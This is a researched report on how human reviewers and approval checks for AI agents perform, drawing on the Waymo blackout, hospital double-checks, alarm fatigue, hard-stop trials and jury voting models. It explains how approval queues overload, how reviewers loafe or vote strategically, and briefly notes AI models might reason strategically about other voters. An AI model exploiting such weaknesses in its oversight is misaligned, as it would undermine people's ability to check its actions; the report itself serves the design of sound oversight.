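Queues also form when a reviewer has spare capacity on average, because requests bunch together. The simplest queueing model assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times are exponentially distributed. Under those assumptions, the average wait before a review begins is ρ/(μ − λ), where λ is the average rate at which requests arrive, μ is the average rate at which the reviewer can process them, and ρ = λ/μ is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use.

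| Share of capacity in use | Average wait, at one minute per review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute |
| 80% | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 99 minutes |
| 100% or more | grows without limit |

When a reviewer goes from being busy 90% of the day to 99%, they do only a tenth more work, but requests wait 11 times as long. A manager who adds agents to fill a reviewer's idle time may therefore cause much longer delays.

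A busy reviewer also recovers slowly from a surge. A reviewer who can handle 60 requests an hour and normally receives 54 is at 90% of capacity, with room for 6 more. If 120 requests arrive in one hour, 60 are left over, and clearing them at 6 an hour takes another ten hours.

Many agents stop work while they wait for a review, which keeps the queue from growing forever but leaves most of them idle. Suppose 50 agents each work for ten minutes between requests, and one reviewer answers one request a minute. Only about 10 agents can then be working at any time. The other 40 are waiting, and doubling the number of agents would not get more work done.

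Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. These measures work best when the overload builds gradually and are harder to apply when one event makes every agent ask for help at once, as happened to a fleet of driverless taxis in 2025.

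### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote operator to confirm that it may go ahead. This is escalation with a fail-closed rule, since the car stays where it is until it gets an answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published days after the blackout, that it had adopted these confirmations out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

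The checks also worked for several hours in this outage. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that some traffic lights were out by noon, but that requests didn't rise far above their usual volume until about 5 pm. Operators then took longer to answer, which left some cars stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. A car could stop more than once, but some accounts, including those by the broadcaster KQED and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The total also includes cars held up by ordinary traffic, not just those stopped at dark lights. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports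 that people had to retrieve stalled vehicles 62 times.

Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day without trouble. So the cars could usually handle a dark signal, and the problem was the need for a person to confirm it. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

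The size of the operator shortage during the blackout is hard to work out. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies, including Waymo, for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all of them refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, but that figure is from February 2026, not the night of the blackout.

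A rough calculation suggests that timing mattered more than the total. If each of the 7,000 crossings led to one request, and each request took an operator one minute, requests spread evenly over 11 hours would arrive at about 11 a minute and occupy 11 operators. If half of the crossings fell within one hour, about 58 requests would arrive each minute, occupying 58 operators for one part of one city. Different assumptions about requests per crossing or review time would change these figures considerably.

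A stalled car can also create more work for the people trying to free it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Smith noted that some of the taxis were blocking others, so operators might have to free particular cars first. Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what the shortage of operators alone would cause. Waymo has not published the data needed to test this.

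The backlog soon affected San Francisco's emergency dispatchers too. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between roughly 3 pm and 8 pm. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building while a dispatcher waited on the line.

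The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A backlog that took hours to clear would explain why the reports came so late, although SFMTA cautions that it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout using its records.

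Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of confirmation requests they send. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals triggers an internal alert so that staff can act sooner. According to SFCTA, the company has also introduced a system for ranking urgent problems. Waymo has told the city that it improved staffing for major incidents.

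When the cars ask operators for help less often, they decide more for themselves. That is a loss only to the extent that the operators' answers are better than the cars' own judgment, and they aren't always better. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator.

A California law required operators of driverless cars to provide, by July 2026, a telephone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. This addresses dispatchers' waiting time but not the queue of requests from the cars. In May 2026, state officials asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated safety plan and an expansion into more of the state on 14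 August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the San Francisco blackout, but the commission's staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review. At San Francisco's hearing in March, Waymo had declined to disclose its ratio of operators to vehicles or to say when it would have more capacity, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge in requests its operators could handle with the larger fleet.

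## Does adding a second reviewer catch more mistakes?

An organisation that worries about missed dangers may ask two people to approve each risky action instead of one. Researchers have tested whether this helps with nurses, inspectors and mock juries. In some settings the second person added nothing, and in others they added as much as multiplying the two people's miss rates would predict. That calculation suggests a large gain, but, like Besanson's theorem, it assumes that people work the same way when they know somebody else is checking too.

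### Two nurses, one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse passes on information that may influence the second, such as the drug's name. Priming can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects.

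In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses, but nurses did one for 36 (1%). They did a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%) and an incomplete check or none for the other 231.

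Where the policy applied, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check than without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). The interval includes a useful reduction in errors, and 36 independent checks are too few to show how well independent checking works. The study is strong evidence that nurses did not do the checks the policy called for, but weaker evidence that a second nurse catches nothing.

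Nurses could choose whether to double-check the remaining 1,577 doses. They double-checked 416, and the odds of an error in those were 29% lower (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). People may check more attentively when they have decided a check is worthwhile, or more careful nurses may choose to check more often. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, by members of the research team, argues against making double-checks mandatory.

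An earlier review of 13 studies by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, disagreed. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* points out that all seven studies that compared error rates found fewer errors with double-checking. However, that count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. One of the seven recorded four errors in seven months with double-checking and five in seven months without it.

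The most informative of the seven is a simulation in which Douglass and colleagues tested whether 43 pairs of nurses would catch two planted errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug. With a double-check, 33% caught the wrong dose and 100% caught the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% with a single check. But the double-check group handled insulin and the single-check group handled a sedative, and nurses may take more care with insulin regardless of how many checks are required.

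The Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends a few independent double-checks at the riskiest points, because nurses who have to do many run out of time to do them properly. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, seems to support checking every drug instead. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no second check did not clearly differ from those that checked every drug, which would be odd if less checking caused more errors. Perhaps some units introduced checks on high-risk drugs because they had already had many errors.

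A record of two approvals also reveals little about what the second person did. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise for hospital staff, participants performed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. Similarly, two names in an agent's approval log show only that two people clicked "Yes".

### When people know that someone else is checking

Social loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested for it with volunteers who ran a simulated chemical plant and had to cross-check an automated system alongside other tasks. Some believed that a partner was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count. These volunteers made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined results were no better than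 one person's. The loafing disappeared among volunteers who expected individual feedback, and pairs then did better than single monitors.

A 25% drop is not always enough to cancel the benefit of a second person. If one reviewer working alone catches a fraction *c* of dangers, two reviewers with independent misses do better than that as long as each still catches more than

1 − √(1 − c).

If two reviewers miss mistakes independently, and each would catch 80% working alone, each could drop to 55%, a loss of almost a third, before the pair did no better than one reviewer working alone. A 25% drop cancels the benefit only if people working alone catch about 90%. If the volunteers caught less than that alone, the partners must also have tended to miss the same failures.

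Later experiments found less loafing. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked volunteers to search blurred images for a rare letter, as a stand-in for reading mammograms. When second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, neither group reduced its effort. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two people searching independently at the solo rate would have found about 64%. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

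In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that Cymek had scripted to look like those of a highly reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, though the difference between second inspectors and people working alone could be due to chance. In the last quarter of the session the marks stopped, as if the partner had grown tired. Pairs still found 67% of the targets in that part, compared with 36% for people working alone. However, Cymek formed these pairs only in the analysis, by combining the second inspectors' finds with those of real first inspectors whose marks they had never seen.

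These volunteers had only one task. In an earlier study by Cymek and Manzey, people did three at once, and those who saw a reliable partner's results cut their checking substantially. A developer who approves commands while doing other work is probably more like the people in that earlier study.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes the experiment most like reviewing an action that a classifier has already passed. In it, 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The robot's marks were complete for the first three-quarters of the session, but then it missed 5 defects. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of these 5 on average, and students working alone found 4.2. The share of these defects that students missed was thus more than twice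 as high with the robot, at 34% compared with 15%.

Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same share of it. The students with the robot seem to have kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. A company that tracked only how long reviewers spend on each request would miss this. The finding needs to be replicated, because the sample was small and the reported significance (p = 0.029) appears to come from a one-sided test.

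Even so, the inattentive person was useful. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects in the whole session, and a person who finds 3.3 of the other 5 raises the total to about 94. Full attention would have raised it to about 95.

### Can extra checkers make a system less safe?

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards could reduce security, for three reasons that also apply to adding approvers.

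- **Common-mode errors** are failures in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, as when every check saw only the command that started the "tidy" script.
- **Shirking** is Sagan's counterpart to social loafing. Each person relies on the others to do the work.
- **Overcompensation** means taking greater risks because the system seems safer. A company with two approvers might let its agents work on a production database that it had previously kept out of their reach.

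Treachery can also be a common cause of failure among guards, because each new guard is an insider who could help an attacker. This risk applies only partly to approvers of AI agent actions. When every approver must agree, one who can only say yes or no cannot get a dangerous action through alone. An approver who also has passwords or access to the systems involved could still help an attacker.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons. Common-mode errors could make the larger system less secure, and shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of those errors. A simulation like this shows that the mechanism is coherent, but doesn't measure how strong it is at a real plant.

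Critics doubted how much follows from Sagan's argument. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that it shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy of little relevance to nuclear security and preferred to start from an analysis of the risks. The experiments on monitoring favour Bunn's reading, because they found pairs that did no better than one person but none that did clearly worse. Overcompensation is harder to test in a laboratory, because it concerns the risks an organisation is willing to take once it has the extra check.

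### Why a careful reviewer might ignore their own evidence

Reviewers can undermine a rule that requires everyone's approval even if they don't slack off or share blind spots. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries that convict only if every juror votes to convict. In the model, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise as the jury grows, although many people assume that requiring unanimity protects the innocent.

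When the model is applied to approvals, running an action corresponds to convicting, and a dangerous action corresponds to an innocent defendant. Suppose five reviewers vote on each action without talking to each other. Half of the actions are dangerous, each reviewer's private impression is right 80% of the time, and a missed danger does four times as much harm as a false block. One reviewer thinks an action looks dangerous and reasons as follows.

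1. My vote matters only if the other four all approve. If any of them refuses, the action stops whatever I do.
2. I should therefore vote as if the other four had approved.
3. If they vote honestly, the action looked harmless to all four. Each impression shifts the odds by a factor of 4 (80% to 20%). One of theirs cancels mine, and the other three make the action 4³ = 64 times as likely to be harmless as dangerous.
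4. I should refuse only if a missed danger is more than 64 times as harmful as a false block. It is only four times as harmful, so I should approve.

Every reviewer can reason this way, but if all of them always approved, their approvals would carry no information and the reasoning would no longer hold. In the model's equilibrium, reviewers approve only some of the actions that look dangerous to them, at a rate where a reviewer with a bad impression gains nothing by switching their vote. In this example, the rate is 2/7. Each reviewer then approves a harmless action with probability 6/7 and a dangerous one with probability 3/7. Four approvals therefore favour harmlessness by 2⁴ = 16 to 1, and the reviewer's own doubt reduces this to 4 to 1, which exactly balances the fourfold harm.

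The same calculation for panels of different sizes gives these results:

| Reviewers | Dangerous actions approved if all vote honestly | Harmless actions blocked if all vote honestly | Dangerous actions approved if all vote strategically | Harmless actions blocked if all vote strategically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 49% | 0.8% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 1.4% | 54% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 87% | 1.9% | 57% |

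With three reviewers, honest voting is still barely worthwhile. Adding more strategic reviewers than that increases both kinds of error. In very large panels, missed dangers approach 2.5% and false blocks approach 60%. Under unanimity, the chance of the more serious error never falls to zero however many people vote, which *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the "Jury Paradox". Under majority rule in the same model, both errors become rare as the group grows.

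The incentive to ignore one's own evidence depends on the stakes. If *r* is the fraction of actions that are dangerous, *p* the accuracy of each impression and *n* the number of reviewers, honest voting breaks down when

[(1 − r)/r] × [p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻² > harm of a missed danger / harm of a false block.

For the deletion of a production database, the right-hand side may well exceed 64, and five reviewers should then trust their own doubts. Larger panels and rarer dangers both give reviewers less reason to do so. Fixed rules and ordinary classifiers don't reason about other checks, so the problem applies to people, and perhaps to AI models that are told who else will vote.

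### Discussion, differing aims and laboratory tests

One objection to the model is that real reviewers can talk, so one who sees a problem can describe it and the others can look again before voting. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested both the model and this objection in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They put volunteers in groups of three or six, gave each person a private clue, and required either a majority or unanimity for the decision that represented conviction. Some groups held a straw poll before the vote.

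Under unanimity, a large fraction of volunteers voted to convict even though their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the model predicts. In the straw polls, people mostly revealed their clues honestly. The model also predicts more wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, but the groups made fewer. Although people voted strategically, they did not do so enough in these small groups to make unanimity the more dangerous rule.

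Discussion helps less when the participants want different things. A security officer who mainly fears missed dangers and a product manager who mainly fears delay both have a reason to exaggerate. In Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), an article about the research, Feddersen suggests that unanimity may not promote discussion as well as people had thought. One possible reason is that someone who can block a decision alone has less need to persuade the others.

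Reviewers can also return to voting honestly when their aims differ. A reviewer who expects to be held personally responsible for approving a disaster has a reason to refuse when worried, whatever the others think, but may also refuse too often. This fits Cymek's finding that expecting individual feedback removed loafing.

The advice to let reviewers talk is in tension with the evidence from hospitals, because a reviewer who hears a colleague's opinion first is in the same position as the primed nurse. A company could ask each reviewer to record a verdict and a reason before seeing the other's, then let them confer. This would keep their first judgments independent while still letting them share what they know, but nobody seems to have tested it on approvals of agent actions.

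### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people without their active involvement. The European Commission gives the example of matching a person in a security-camera picture with indexed pictures from the internet. The definition does not cover a face-recognition gate at a stadium entrance, because people have to step in front of it.

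The text, as reproduced by the compliance firm Blue Note Logic, bars the organisation that uses the system from acting or making a decision based on an identification unless that identification "has been separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural ...". Both people must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". There is an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the requirement as disproportionate. These are also some of the settings where authorities have most reason to use such systems.

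The rule is not yet in force. Obligations for this class of high-risk system were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). This was partly because the technical standards were late. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval in June. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment is largely cosmetic and mostly bought time.

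Evidence from hospitals suggests that much will depend on how organisations interpret "separately". The word points towards independent checks, but the paragraph does not expressly forbid showing the second person the first person's answer. The hospital Westbrook studied had a policy calling for independence, but its nurses worked independently only 1% of the time. An organisation that wants real independence probably has to build it into the software, for example by hiding each verdict until both people have answered.

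Even if the verdicts were hidden, both verifiers would still depend on the system because they start from the match it proposes, as the students started from the robot's marks. If the software has confused two people who look alike, both verifiers may make the same mistake. Showing each verifier several similar faces without marking the system's choice might make shared mistakes less likely.

Strategic voting could matter even with two verifiers if the system is usually right. Suppose 99% of its matches are correct and each verifier's impression is right 80% of the time. A lone verifier who doubts a match should reject it if a wrong identification is more than about 25 times as harmful as losing a correct one. If a second verifier must also confirm, the first should assume the second has done so, which raises the threshold to 99 times. If the relative harm is between those thresholds, a verifier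 who would reject the match when working alone now has a reason to let it pass.

Governments considering using the exception will have to judge whether the second person is worth the cost. Westbrook's main result could support dropping the second person, but it describes almost entirely primed checks, so it provides little evidence about two people who each examine the match before learning what the other decided.

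## What have hospitals found out about alarms and hard stops?

Hospitals have used automated warnings for decades, so researchers know far more about how people respond to them than about how people respond to approval prompts for AI agents. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's readings look dangerous. Prescribing software warns doctors about risky orders and blocks some of them.

### Why monitors sound so often

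A bedside monitor measures vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm if one stays above its upper limit or below its lower limit for a few seconds. Its software also looks for abnormal heart rhythms.

A false alarm takes a minute or two of a nurse's time, which is far less serious than missing a cardiac arrest that could kill the patient. Manufacturers also choose the standard alarm limits without knowing who the patient will be. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, they therefore deliberately choose settings with low specificity, so the alarms often sound for patients who need no help.

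A patient is subject to many alarm limits at once, often from several machines, though each limit may be sensible. *Clinical Alarms in intensive care* (Bridi, Louro and da Silva, 2014) reports 426 alarms in 40 hours in one coronary care unit. Monitors produced 227 of them, and infusion pumps, ventilators and other equipment produced the other 199. A hospital that counted only monitor alarms would have missed nearly half.

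The most thorough count is in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), which recorded every monitor alarm for all 461 patients in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 381,560 made a sound and the rest were silent text messages. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

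Four nurse scientists then reviewed all 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms, using the recorded signals to check whether each rhythm had occurred. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm.

One patient produced 5,725 of the reviewed alarms (45%), but the result doesn't depend on that patient. Even if all 5,725 were false, about 80% of the rest must have been false too. The 88.8% figure covers less than people often assume, because the reviewed alarms made up only about 3% of those that sounded. The researchers did not check the alarms for low oxygen or high blood pressure.

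A correct alarm may still need no response. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Treatment guidelines apply when the rhythm lasts at least 30 seconds, and only 12 of the alarms, about 1 in 320, were for real episodes that long. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

Many of the false alarms were avoidable. The monitors recorded seven views of the heart's electrical activity but did not use all of them to detect heartbeats. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one of the seven views showed a heartbeat.

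Other alarms continued because nobody adjusted the settings. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, while the alarm limit was 130. The monitor raised 15,433 alarms for the high heart rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, which the staff already knew about. Including other alarms, it averaged 211 an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the rhythm alarm into a silent message.

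### Do needless alarms make nurses slower to respond?

In 2010, the American press reported the death of a patient whose monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, the hospital name for alert fatigue, had contributed to the death.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a warning about such cases in 2013. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. Hospitals report these events voluntarily, so the true number is probably much higher. But the count also includes alarms that staff had switched off or set incorrectly, which can cause a death even if everyone is paying attention. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*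 cites an analysis in which nearly all of the most serious monitoring incidents involved a failure of people or procedures rather than technology, though that category is much broader than fatigue.

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) tested for alarm fatigue directly by filming 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They classed an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on an ordinary ward.

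The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window, and compared this with the number of needless alarms for the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
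|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

In intensive care, nurses were consistently slower to respond after many needless alarms. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but a quarter of the alarms in the busiest group went unanswered for almost an hour or longer.

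Fatigue is one explanation, but the nurses may also have been judging sensibly from experience. A nurse who has found the same child well after ten alarms has good reason to finish with another patient before answering the eleventh. The texts nurses received gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so past experience was often the best guide they had. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill their patients were.

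A larger study by the same group supports the second explanation. Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017), in *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, analysed 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 children. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, as Becker's Hospital Review reported, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. But nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. They also responded faster if an earlier alarm had needed intervention, as Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* noted. The number of recent needless alarms does not appear to have been associated with response time.

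Nurses thus seem to give more attention to alarms that are more likely to matter, which resembles the shift in standards that Wolfe's group found when targets were rare. Workload and tiredness still affected response times. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes and those with more than one in 10.6 minutes, and response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift. If that increase compounds, responses in the eighth hour take more than twice as long as in the second.

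### Warnings that doctors can override

Prescribing software compares each order with the patient's record and warns the doctor about problems such as allergies or dangerous drug combinations. Most of these warnings are soft stops, which the doctor can override by dismissing them or giving a reason. Doctors override between 49% and 96% of them, according to a review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017).

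Many warnings are wrong or concern a risk the doctor has already considered, so a high override rate does not show that doctors are careless. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) reviewed a sample of overridden drug-interaction warnings in primary care and judged about two-thirds of the overrides appropriate. The remaining third is still worrying if the drug combinations are dangerous.

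Few researchers make this distinction. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of warnings for doctors. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate, and only one gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue. That definition used the number of alerts, which may cause fatigue but doesn't show that it has occurred. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

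The remedy depends on why doctors override warnings. If they are tired of warnings in general, we would expect them to override all kinds at similar rates, and fewer warnings may help. If they wrongly override one kind more often than others, they may be misjudging how serious it is. Ray and colleagues suggest that describing the danger more clearly might then work better than making the warning appear in fewer cases, because it could fail to appear when a patient needs it.

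Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of why doctors and nurse practitioners ignore warnings. One was overload, where people get too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, which is much the same as habituation. The 112 clinicians they studied, all in New York, received about 1.3 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug warnings.

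Clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder they received per visit. It also fell by 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode later repeats 88% of the time. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference to acceptance.

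The 30% figure implies that extra reminders can be counterproductive. Suppose a clinician accepts a single reminder with probability *p*, and each additional one multiplies the chance of accepting any of them by 0.7. With *n* reminders per visit, the expected number accepted is

*n* × *p* × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹.

This equals *p* for one reminder, 1.40*p* for two, 1.47*p* for three and 1.37*p* for four. On these assumptions, a fourth reminder would lower the total number accepted, and the median clinician in the study already received 3.2 per visit. Turan's model of a tiring reviewer shows the same pattern, but this calculation uses a measured effect. However, the study compared different clinicians, and those with more reminders also tended to have more complicated patients, so showing one clinician fewer reminders might help less than the formula suggests.

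The data did not support desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came later in the season had probably already had the vaccine. However, six reminders are not many, and clinicians who already received thousands a year may have been largely desensitised before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

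Doctors accepted below 1% of drug warnings, a much lower rate than for reminders. At that rate, a soft stop does little except add a click, so a hospital that considers a particular drug combination dangerous has a reason to try a hard stop, a warning that the doctor cannot override on the spot.

### A trial of a hard stop

In 2006, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomised trial of a nearly absolute block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led the trial, called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

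Pharmacists at the hospital already telephoned doctors who ordered both drugs to warn them about the combination, but some doctors prescribed it anyway. The researchers assigned 986 clinicians to continue with this system and 985 to receive the new block (Strom and Schinnar 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*). If a clinician in the second group ordered both drugs, or one for a patient already on the other, the order did not go through and a window appeared describing the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

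Clinicians could get past the block by either phoning the pharmacy or entering that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, a common reason for giving it to people with HIV. They gave this reason for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, they recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not show it.

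| | Hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

The hard stop halved the share of orders that clinicians repeated. Strom and Schinnar describe the intervention group as 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.12, and odds ratios exaggerate differences when an outcome is common. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

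The researchers also looked each month for patients whom the block had kept from getting a drug they needed. They found four:

- one patient received the antibiotic three days late;
- one critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic to prevent an infection;
- one patient received warfarin a day late;
- one patient received warfarin three days late.

None of the four had an infection or blood clot that the delay could have caused. But the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early, in February 2007. At first, the board had doubted whether the trial was ethical because its members were so sure the block would work that they worried about the patients who would not get it.

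The intervention group's alerts involved only 52 patients, and about 8% of them went without a needed drug for a day or more. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. It is also unclear how much of this was extra harm, because the researchers counted delays they could attribute to the block. The control group therefore had no equivalent figure, and a pharmacist's call might sometimes delay a drug too.

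It is still unknown whether the block did more good than harm. If 13.5% of the 194 alerts would have ended without a reorder anyway, the block prevented about 85 reorders, or roughly 21 for each delay. It was therefore worthwhile only if an average delay did less harm than 21 of those drug combinations would have done. Most patients who take both drugs don't have a serious bleed, and a three-day gap in warfarin is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. The trial did not measure bleeding, so the board was weighing delays for four identifiable patients against an unmeasured benefit.

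The trial's measure of success had a flaw that matters for any veto, because a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed counted as having responded as desired. Conversely, a clinician ordering warfarin who followed the alert's instruction to discontinue the antibiotic first and then reordered warfarin may have counted as a failure. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 reorders in the intervention group were for warfarin. The monthly search for delays revealed the problem because it covered what happened to the patients.

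After the trial, the hospitals went back to having pharmacists call. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

### Do hard stops work elsewhere?

Other hospitals have had better results. A systematic review by Powers and colleagues (2018) covered 32 articles on hard stops. Care delivery improved in 11 of the 15 studies that measured it, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. Individual studies reported fewer preventable blood clots in trauma patients and fewer allergic-type reactions to drugs. Hard stops did better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them.

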